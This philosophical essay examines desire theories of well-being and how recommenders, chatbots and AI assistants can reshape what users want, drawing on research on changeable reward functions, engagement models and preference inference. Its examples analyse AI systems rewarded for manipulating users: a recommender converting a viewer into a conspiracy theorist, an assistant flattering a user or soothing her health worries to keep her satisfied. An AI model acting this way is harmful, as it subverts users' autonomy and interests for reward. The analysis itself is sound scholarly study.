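Dale Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples are bad for the people in them, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad for those people.

To test this, suppose the surveyor has a sister who grew up where every firm hired women and who always wanted to run a home. At forty the sisters have the same desires and lead the same lives. If we think both would be better off with an income of their own, then the problem is the missing income, not adaptation. If we think only the surveyor has lost out, a summative theorist can point to the years when she badly wanted a career and couldn't have one. Her sister had no such years, so the surveyor's life as a whole has gone worse, even though nothing is wrong with what she wants now.

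*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) responds to Dorsey with a psychological account of what makes adaptive preferences irrational, while acknowledging that philosophers agree on very little about what is wrong with them. Even if that account is correct, it does not show that satisfying an irrational desire does a person no good. Heathwood's thirsty man, for example, gains something by drinking from the river even though doing so is unwise.

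Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on the time from which we judge it. The surveyor might reasonably dread at twenty that she will stop caring about surveying, and reasonably be glad at forty that she has. This makes the rise in her score easier to believe, since the score describes her life from the later point of view. But she can't use it at twenty to decide whether to let her ambition fade.

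The charge of adaptation may be wrong in the case of disability. A man loses his sight, longs for a year to see again, and then builds a life that he wants as much as his old one. As in the surveyor's ledger, an old desire fades, new ones grow, and his score rises, though he remains blind. Sighted observers may conclude that he has only learned to settle for less. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) points to the growing number of disabled people who report that they are fine, and resists explaining such reports away as adaptation. We normally believe people who tell us that they are happy with their lives. To treat these reports differently, we have to assume that disability is bad for people, which is what the reports are evidence about. The same reasoning would let anyone dismiss the contentment of gay people by assuming that it is bad to be gay.

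This doesn't make every report reliable, as the case of the Bengal widows shows, but it does suggest that a rising score doesn't by itself show that the desire theory is wrong. Many people will accept that the blind man is doing as well as his score implies, and they may resist the same conclusion about the surveyor mainly because the firms treated her unjustly. A desire theorist can condemn that injustice and still hold that she is now doing well. The theorist must also accept that if her desires would never change back, the career has come too late to do her any good. This conclusion is harsh but less absurd than it first appears, because it is a reason to have opened the profession sooner.

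### Companion chatbots and low expectations

Similar worries arise about people who use AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help shape what people want, and mention users who become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and romantic partners. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system may become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to "induce, intensify, or narrow". Both papers argue that these changes should affect how we judge AI, but neither offers new evidence that users have adapted as Elster's fox did.

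Suppose a man has failed for years to make friends, and starts spending his evenings with a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner. His longing for human company fades, and his score rises. Baber would ask whether he would accept a dinner invitation from a colleague he liked. If he would, the chatbot is his second choice and he would be better off with friends. If he would rather stay in with the chatbot, and dinner would not revive his old desire, an actual-desire theory implies that the invitation is worth nothing to him. As with disability, we shouldn't assume he is settling for less just because we wouldn't want his life.

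People can also adapt to a poor service. Someone whose repeated complaints to an online shop go unanswered may stop expecting a reply, and eventually stop minding. If the shop then asks how satisfied she is, she may rate it higher than she did a year earlier, even though it still doesn't answer complaints.

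## If an AI system changes what people want, which desires should judge it?

To judge whether a companion chatbot has been good for the man whose longing for company faded, a desire theorist has to choose between the desires he had when he started using it and the ones he has now. The principle of giving people what they want doesn't specify when they have to want it. Richard Brandt thought this was the fundamental difficulty for desire theories. He pointed out in 1982 that someone may now want an event that they did not want in the past and will later wish had never happened.

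### Desires that do not last

Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday. As the day approaches, his interests change, and when it arrives he is strongly averse to jumping. If he won't spend later years regretting that he didn't jump, he seems better off not jumping, no matter how long or how strongly he used to want to.

The simplest answer is *concurrentism*, the view that a desire counts only if the person has it when the thing desired happens. R. M. Hare expressed the idea in 1981 by counting only "now-for-now" and "then-for-then" preferences. A person's wishes today about today count, as will their wishes next year about next year, but today's wishes about next year do not. Heathwood used the same requirement to deal with Sidgwick's "Dead Sea apples", things that people want but find disappointing once they get them.

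Concurrentism is harder to accept about the dead. Some people who follow a dead friend's funeral wishes believe they are doing it for the friend's benefit. One explanation is that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the person wants the thing only if they still want it when the time comes. The wish to skydive is presumably conditional in this way, unlike the funeral wish, so a theory could ignore lapsed desires that were conditional and still count the rest. Dale Dorsey suggested in 2013 that satisfying a past desire does benefit the person, but at the time when they had the desire. On that view, jumping at forty would make Heathwood's thirties slightly better. He could still reasonably decline to jump if he cares only about present and future benefits.

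Later regret is also a problem. If Heathwood stays on the ground and then spends years wishing he had jumped, perhaps he should have forced himself to jump. Hare's rule excludes those later wishes because they are about an earlier time. Heathwood tentatively suggests a theory that counts wishes about the present and past but ignores wishes about the future. A possible reason is that people are often aware that a wish about the present or past has come true, but can't yet experience the satisfaction of a wish about next year.

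This asymmetry would benefit anyone whose business is changing people's desires, because the theory would count a person's later approval of how they changed but ignore their earlier objection to living as they now do.

Other philosophers try to take account of all of a person's selves. Krister Bykvist argued in 2006 that someone facing a choice should consider how each person they could become would evaluate the life they would then be leading. Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people should decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want, so a man of forty's decision depends partly on how much weight he gives to himself at thirty and at fifty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find difficulties in both proposals. Bykvist's proposal relies on the judgement of future selves, which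 is unwise if someone has manipulated them. Pettigrew does not settle how people should choose the weights, and if they choose them afresh at each decision, they may abandon plans they made earlier.

### How long a desire lasts

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that concurrentism also gives the wrong weight to desires that come and go. Suppose a furious driver wants to shout at another motorist, and this desire has strength 9 and lasts three minutes. A writer has wanted to finish her book for six years, with strength 5. If only a desire's strength at the moment of satisfaction matters, shouting benefits the driver nearly twice as much as finishing the book benefits the writer. And if the writer's desire drops to 2 on the afternoon she finishes, the book does her less than half as much good as it would have that morning, when the strength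 was still 5.

A concurrentist can reply that the driver's wish only feels strong. How strong a desire feels is different from how strong it is, since people may badly want to keep their jobs and rarely feel anything about it. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this distinction but thinks it only makes the problem less common, because some brief desires really are strong and lasting desires still fluctuate.

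Heathwood handles fluctuating desires by treating each desire as lasting only an instant, or a very brief interval, so a long experience contains many small satisfactions in a row. Mariqueo-Russell objects that if an instant lasts one second, a ninety-minute football match contains 5,400 satisfactions, while reaching the summit of Everest contains only one. The climber may gain more satisfactions by staying pleased about the summit for years, but not if she has little time left to live.

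Mariqueo-Russell would instead use the average strength of a desire over its whole life, and give extra weight to desires that people have held for longer. The book then easily outweighs the shouting. This theory would also give little weight to many of the desires that an advertisement or a video feed stirs up, because they pass within an hour. But it doesn't protect against lasting change. If a product altered someone's tastes ten years ago, they have now held the new desires for ten years, so those desires get extra weight too.

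### Does it matter where a desire came from?

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in rich countries the process that satisfies wants also creates them, because firms advertise and people come to want what their neighbours buy. He called this the dependence effect. In his example, demons give a man a passion for silk shirts every morning, and finding him shirts would be sensible. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each shirt stirred them to greater efforts, it would be less clear that he should keep looking for shirts. Galbraith concluded that we can't defend more production by appealing to wants that production creates. Parfit uses his example of an addictive drug to raise a similar worry about individuals.

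Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. People learn nearly all their wants from others, he argued, apart from a few basic needs such as food and shelter. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but this doesn't make literature unimportant. He added that producers can influence tastes but can't determine them, because each is only one influence among many.

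Hayek seems right that an acquired desire can be well worth satisfying. If the monk had gone to the grange, he would have learned to love the garden by working in it. Hayek's point about competition is less reassuring when a single company chooses most of what someone watches in an evening and can measure how each choice affects what they do next.

Heathwood also denies that the origin of a desire matters in itself. He imagines watching infomercials late at night until he wants nothing more than a Flowbee, a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner. If clever marketing is the only source of the desire, he probably won't want the Flowbee when it arrives, so concurrentism implies that he gains nothing. If he still wants it but broke his budget to buy it, getting it may be good in itself but bad on balance. If he can afford it and remains pleased with it, he is better off, even though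 an infomercial made him want it.

Some people would say he doesn't *really* want a Flowbee. Heathwood thinks this makes sense only if it means that the desire conflicts with many of the man's other desires, in which case satisfying it may leave him worse off overall. This account works well for a gadget but less well for a thorough change of outlook, because someone who acquires new opinions and friends along with a new desire may have few old desires left that conflict with it.

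### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically. AI researchers often describe a system's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step. The researchers look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. If the system serves a person, the reward function is a numerical stand-in for what that person wants, and the usual methods assume that this function stays the same.

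Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the person is always in some cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R(θ). An action can change the person as well as the world, so the model needs the probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that action *a*, in world state *s* with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. Different versions of the person can give the same step different scores. If no policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

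Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy videos or leave him alone at each time step. At first, Bob scores a step with videos at −100 and a step without them at +10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a step with videos at +100 and a step without them at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original preferences.

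Suppose that the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, and adds up the scores:

| Number of steps | Leaves Bob alone | Shows videos at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −100 |
| 2 | +20 | 0 |
| 3 | +30 | +100 |
| 10 | +100 | +800 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to increase its total reward over time, come close to this objective. These recommenders typically count each click as a reward, and users click based on what they want at that moment. However, most recommenders in use optimize only for the user's next response.

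The system in the example applies concurrentism to Bob. It counts his objection to the first video. But Bob also starts out wishing never to see these videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Hare's rule excludes that wish because Bob has it before the time it is about.

A weighted average of Bob's original and new desires can bring back the system's incentive to convert him. Suppose we score each later video by giving weight *w* to his original desires and 1 − *w* to his new ones. The video then scores −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*), which is 100 − 200*w*. Converting him never raises the total score if this is no more than the +10 from leaving him alone, so his original desires need a weight of at least 0.45. With a weight of 0.4, the system still converts him if its horizon is longer than twelve steps. It is hard to say why his original desires should get a weight of 0.45 rather than 0.4.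 If Bob chooses the weights, converting him may also change his choice.

A concurrentist could accept that Bob is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the original Bob's −100 and the converted Bob's +100 are on the same scale, which many philosophers and economists would dispute. The original Bob also couldn't protect himself by objecting more strongly as the horizon gets longer, because the converted Bob could exaggerate in return.

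The concurrentist can reply more convincingly that the example leaves out almost everything else Bob wants. A real Bob would also want to know the truth and to stay on speaking terms with his sister, and his conversion might frustrate both desires for years. It could then be bad for him on balance, like the cherry pie. But this depends on his circumstances, and if his sister is a conspiracy theorist too, his conversion may be good for him on balance.

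Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same rewards and probabilities. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once it has got her to work out, she is glad, and wants it to nudge her in future even when she is tired and doesn't want it to. Many people would nudge Diana but not convert Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only the rewards and probabilities can treat them differently. One of the few things that could distinguish Bob from Diana is the origin of their desires, which seemed irrelevant in the case of the Flowbee.

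### Eight ways to score the system

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose desires they use to evaluate each step. They liken three of them to existing philosophical views, as the table shows. The other comparisons are looser and are not theirs.

| Objective | Which desires judge | Similar view | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Concurrentism | Converts Bob |
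| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Trust in hindsight | Converts Bob even with a one-step horizon |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Parfit's present-aim theory (their comparison) | Locks in old desires, or makes a reluctant poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | An idealized-desire theory, with freedom from influence in place of information | Still makes a reluctant poet |
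| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at each step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Concurrentism with a right not to be influenced | Usually permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Concurrentism without foresight | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer treats as correct | Ideal-observer theory (their comparison) | Leaves the designer to choose the set |
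| Unanimity | Every set the person could come to have | Pettigrew's test for nudges (their comparison) | Often permits only inaction |

The obvious remedy for Bob is initial reward, which judges everything by the desires a person starts with. A system that uses it seems to have nothing to gain by changing those desires. Parfit's present-aim theory similarly holds that people should act on their present aims, without giving special weight to aims they will have later.

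A system judged by a person's original desires can still have a reason to change them, as an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. Suppose each step scores +10 by his original desires (an invented figure), and he lives as a poet for ten steps. Judged by those desires, the total is +100 however miserable he becomes, so the system should make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. Judged by the desires he has while living as a poet, the total is −100. The system gets no reward for his new desires, but it changes him anyway because living as a poet makes him stop wanting to be one.

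Initial reward can also lock in desires that a person would be better off losing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy by that measure is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever stops. Updating the system regularly may not help, since Bob will keep asking for the same videos. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If he starts out approving of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

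Final reward relies on the plausible idea that people judge best in hindsight. But a system can influence how a person will later judge it, and the objection Bob had before he was influenced then doesn't count at all. Training an assistant on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this objective, and can reward flattery.

The natural-shifts objective allows only the growth that would have happened without the system, so a tutor or therapist gets no credit for helping someone want better things than they otherwise would have. It does not help Derek either, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The constrained objective protects both Derek and Bob by ruling out any policy that alters how their desires develop, but in most of the examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

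A myopic system never works towards a conversion that raises its reward only later. But it will give a user clickbait that they find rewarding at first, even if it leaves them disillusioned with everything the feed recommends. A system with a longer horizon can take that later disillusionment into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues analyze simple cases in which a person can move from one cognitive state to another but not back. They prove that if the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that adds up real-time rewards will make the change, whether or not anybody wanted it, provided its horizon is long enough.

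The privileged-reward objective avoids these problems if the designer chooses the right set of desires. But the designer needs some way to tell which version of Bob or Diana is authoritative, so the objective has the same problems as the ideal-advisor theory. Even a good choice may not be enough. If Derek's ambitious self is authoritative, the system again makes him a miserable poet.

Carroll and colleagues proposed a unanimity rule, under which a policy passes only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The designer then picks a passing policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Pettigrew suggested a similar test for *nudges*, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had argued that a nudge is legitimate if the person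 judges afterwards that it left them better off. The converted Bob would judge his conversion this way, so Pettigrew required people to approve of a nudge both before and after it.

Bob's original self rates any exposure to the videos as worse than none, so only inaction passes. Diana's tired self also rejects every nudge. The rule selects inaction in four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples.

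The rule also gives a veto to people who may never exist. Suppose an AI reading tutor could turn a child against books, though nobody would ever use it that way. The child who hated books would rate the lessons as worse than no lessons, so the rule forbids them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a video feed but too strict for tutors and therapists, whose job is partly to change what people want.

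### Asking people how they want to change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest considering what people think about the change itself. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences form, not which ones to have. Someone may be happy to love jazz and still object to having acquired the taste from subliminal messages.

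Franklin and colleagues use these preferences to distinguish permissible change from manipulation. They follow the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with people's autonomy because they can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On this account, learning and deliberate character planning are acceptable ways to change preferences, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues cite, similarly prohibited AI systems from using subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. The version the EU adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

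This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently. Bob never asked anyone to change his opinions, but Diana accepted the trainer's method in advance if she installed it because she wanted something to get her off the couch.

It also helps with another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Alice has health problems, and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If her doctor has told her she has recovered, the assistant would be overbearing to refuse. But suppose its training rewarded it for keeping her satisfied, and it spent months soothing her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than encouragement to eat well. She now sincerely wants the fast food, and may even approve of how she came to want it, but she would have been horrified at the start.

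A system can also change people's preferences about change. After his conversion, Bob may be grateful that the videos changed his views. If we count only what he thought beforehand, we bring back the problem of locking in old desires, because someone brought up to distrust all outside ideas would object in advance to any process that might change their mind. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak preference about change shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary desire, but they don't say how to balance the two.

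Bob's objection to how he acquired a desire doesn't show that satisfying the desire does him no good. A desire theorist could treat the objection as one more desire that his conversion frustrates, which would count against the conversion without settling whether it leaves him worse off overall. Or the objection could be a reason why nobody is entitled to convert him, even if he would be better off. This second use seems more promising, because we can then condemn the conversion without showing that Bob is doing badly.

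Some later work abandons satisfied preferences as the standard. Kanwal and Tran argue that the task is to regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want a person's values to develop coherently, with good information and without manipulation, in ways the person endorses on reflection and that leave them more capable. They also separate passing wants from practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and general values. This usefully distinguishes an app that affects which song someone plays next from one that affects what sort of person they are trying to be. But the converted Bob might endorse his new values on reflection, and a desire theorist would ask why coherence is good for somebody who doesn't care about it.

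In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A tutor could then be allowed to change what its pupils want in ways that would be improper for an online shop. This approach handles the case of the reading lessons better than the unanimity rule does, but it doesn't settle whether the change makes the pupils better off.

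### Do real recommenders change what people want?

The examples of Bob, Derek and Diana show what a system would be rewarded for doing if people changed in the ways the examples assume, but they are not evidence that people do change in those ways. Simulations have a similar limitation. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and three co-authors trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences depended partly on what they had seen. Training for long-term engagement shifted these preferences in ways the researchers considered undesirable, and penalizing such shifts reduced them. The simulation shows that the incentive exists if users respond as the researchers programmed them to, but it doesn't show how far real users respond that way.

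Psychologists have direct evidence that choosing can change preferences. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happened most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. If recommendations work the same way, a feed could more easily give someone without firm preferences a taste for true crime than turn someone like Bob, who starts out hating conspiracy videos, into a conspiracy theorist.

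Field evidence about recommenders is more limited. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mark Alfano and others as finding that these systems recommend extremist content to keep users engaged. But the study examined what YouTube recommended, and we can't infer from that what viewers came to want.

Experiments with real users are more informative. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Switching to the ranked feed made people's views more conservative on some political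 questions, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

The two experiments may be compatible. Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people lose a ranked feed they are used to, and Gauthier and colleagues also found that this has little effect. If a feed changes people mainly when they first start using it, taking it away later will reveal little of its effect.

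Both experiments measured political opinions, which are only partly about what people want. A more direct test would randomly assign new users to different recommenders and, months later, offer them all the same selection of videos. If the people who had been shown more true crime then chose more of it, the recommender would have changed what they choose. It would be harder to tell whether they had come to want it or had merely got into the habit of watching it.

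## What can a user's behaviour show about what the user wants?

A record of what someone watched doesn't show whether they wanted to watch it or did so out of habit, but recommender systems usually treat such records as evidence of what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these systems to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

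Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform whose only aim is to please its users. Even this platform can fail them, because it can measure how long they stay but not how much good the visit does them. People who regret the time they spend on a platform often blame its business model, since longer visits bring in more advertising money, but the problem can arise without that incentive.

### A model with two selves

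In the model, a user sees a stream of items, such as videos, one at a time. A reflective self looks ahead and decides whether the visit is worthwhile. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do with the time each item takes.
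- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then carries the user on to the next item before the reflective self can decide whether to stop.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

A visit has two parts. During the first, the reflective self still wants more. It has a probability of 1 − *q* of being finished after each item, so this part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W* more than the alternative. During the second part, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted item is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on. These chances add up to an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items. Each one costs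 *W*, because it is worth nothing to the reflective self and takes up time. This gives two formulas:

Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, the formulas give these results:

| *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Utility |
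|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

In the first four rows, the platform makes its videos increasingly moreish. Visits get longer while the user gets less out of them, so the platform seems to be doing well until *p* rises above 5/6 and the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with zero utility.

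In the last row, the platform has instead found videos that the reflective self wants to keep watching for longer. The average visit again lasts fifteen items, but it is now worth 7.5 to the user. Average session length alone can't distinguish this success from the failure in the row above.

Moreish content isn't always worse for the user. Suppose that more moreish videos are also better ones, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, with *q* still at 0.9. At *p* = 0.5, an item is worth 1.7 and the visit is worth 7 − 1 = 6, compared with 5 when nothing is moreish. This is the most a visit can be worth to this user. If the platform increases *p* further, visits get longer and their value falls, reaching zero at about nineteen items.

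Long visits can be a bad sign even when impulse plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to sit through a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have done. With *p* = 0, *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1.2, the visit lasts twenty items but is worth only 4, less than the ten-item visit in the first row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that keeps users longest can differ from the content that is best for them only if it is more moreish or holds their interest for longer with items of lower value. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length does users little harm.

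A platform can learn more by counting how many people visit. As the content becomes more moreish, people with better things to do will be the first to stop visiting, so longer visits from fewer people are a warning sign. But this relies on the model's assumption that people can predict how a visit will go. Someone who underestimated how moreish the videos were might keep coming back even at *p* = 0.9, when the average visit would last nineteen items and be worth −4.

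### Whose desires does the model count?

The model's main assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the user's "actual" preferences. Once the reflective self wants no more items, the model gives further items no value, however much the impulsive self likes them.

A summative theorist who counts every desire would reject this. In the visit with *p* = 5/6, the user watches five unwanted items on average. Suppose each satisfies an impulsive desire worth 1.2. Each is then worth 0.2 more than the alternative, so the visit is worth 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6 instead of 0. On this theory, the moreish videos are better for the user than the ones with no pull.

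Heathwood would count the extra items in the visit's favour only if they genuinely attracted the user. An informed-desire theorist would object instead that a person can reflect calmly and still be ignorant. Someone might deliberately set aside an hour for health videos without knowing that the advice in them is false.

The assumption fits better with theories that count only the desires people want to have and, less closely, with theories that count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole. Kleinberg and colleagues need an assumption like this to say that a visit went badly. Theirs is reasonable for someone who keeps trying to cut down, but less reasonable for someone who enjoys the extra half hour and merely feels that they ought to be doing something more useful.

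### Why more data does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a platform could not discover what people want from their behaviour alone, however much data it collected. They imagine a program that is given a full description of what a person would do in every possible situation. The program's task is to explain this behaviour by dividing it into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and lapses.

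The difficulty is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. Consider again the woman who watches sixty short videos when she could be asleep. Her behaviour fits all of these explanations:

- She wants the videos more than she wants sleep, and acts accordingly.
- She wants sleep more, but gives in to impulse whenever the app offers another video.
- She hates the videos, and reliably does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.

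The last explanation is absurd, but it predicts the same sixty views as the others. Putting her in new situations wouldn't help us choose between them, because each explanation can include a planner that predicts whatever she would do there.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. This doesn't rule out the absurd explanation, because a programmer can produce it from a sensible one by reversing all the desires and then reversing the planner. These reversals add very little to the program, so an explanation that gives a person's real desires is about as simple as one that gives their exact opposites.

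Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless, such as that the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing, or that they want nothing and just behave in this way. A sensible explanation has to be longer because it must describe each bias and how strong it is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support this part of their argument, which they call a conjecture. Their argument about opposite desires is firmer, though it too assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

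They conclude that anyone who infers desires from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong. We make such assumptions about each other all the time, and we often agree about who is acting against their own wishes. A company that treats clicks as a neutral record of what people want is also making one, namely that people click on what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues make a different assumption, and their verdict on the extra videos depends on it.

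A theory could avoid the problem by counting only behavioural desires, which people's choices reveal by definition. But Heathwood's cases suggest that satisfying these desires may do people no good.

The argument also applies to what people say, since speaking is a kind of behaviour. The woman's statement that she wishes she had gone to sleep is evidence about her desires only if we assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That is usually a safe assumption, and probably safer than assuming that she wanted every video she watched.

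### Separating value from temptation

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) show how much a platform could learn with a modest assumption about how people err. They give each item two scores for each user, one for enrichment, which is the value the user gets from the item, and one for temptation, which is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment has more influence on ratings than on choices, because people usually think harder when they rate something.

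Suppose that enrichment makes up a quarter of the weight when a person chooses and three quarters when they rate. These are roughly the typical weights in the paper's simulations. With invented scores, three videos might compare like this:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
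| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A platform that knows the last two columns and the weights can calculate the first two. If it wrongly assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, it would estimate the documentary's enrichment at 6.5 instead of 8 and the cat video's at 3.5 instead of 2. In practice, the platform would also have to estimate the weights, and its estimates would depend on the form of the model.

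The best video to recommend depends on what the user would otherwise do, as well as on how enriching each video is. Suppose the alternative is scrolling through bad news on another app, which has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 7, and so a score of 5.5 when the user is choosing. If the platform recommends the documentary, the user leaves to scroll and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the cat video, the user stays and gets 2, and if it recommends the science show, the user stays and gets 6. Now suppose the user is a student who ought to be revising for an exam, and revising has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, which gives it a score of 3.75. The platform would then do best to recommend the documentary or nothing, since either would send the student back to work.

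Anwar and colleagues prove that if a platform knew all these scores, and how likely each alternative was to be available, its best strategy would be to recommend whichever item gives the user the most expected enrichment in each round, counting what the user would get by going elsewhere. In their simulations, this strategy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the researchers had to simulate which films people had chosen, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. These results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they are not evidence that people do.

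The paper also leaves open whether enrichment is what people say they prefer, what benefits them in the long run, or something else they care about. A desire theorist would have to choose, and the choice would affect which questions a platform should ask its users.

### Asking people

Many platforms ask users how satisfied they are with an item or a visit. These surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a good guide. If changes that lengthen visits also make people less satisfied, the platform should rely less on engagement. Comparing the long and short visits of the same users is a less reliable test. When *p* is 5/6 and *q* is 0.9, the average value of a visit is zero, but the very longest visits tend to be good, because the reflective self usually kept wanting more for most of their length.

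A survey about a single item also can't show what the user would have done instead of the whole visit. The woman in bed might give each of the sixty videos four stars and still wish she had slept. People who answer right after watching may also still be influenced by whatever tempted them.

Asking people later may help. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations and viewing, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matched their goals. Their answers could reveal the lost sleep, and they come closer to the judgements that matter on a global theory. But a month is long enough for a recommender to have influenced the person's goals, as it did with Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories. People may also report regret because they think they should have been doing something worthier, even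 though they would gladly do the same again.

Even if people report their regret accurately, a platform shouldn't simply try to minimize it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who never opens the app has no regretful use. In the earlier example where more moreish videos were also better, the best setting left the user with an average of one unwanted item per visit. Removing it would have reduced the value of the visit from 6 to 5.

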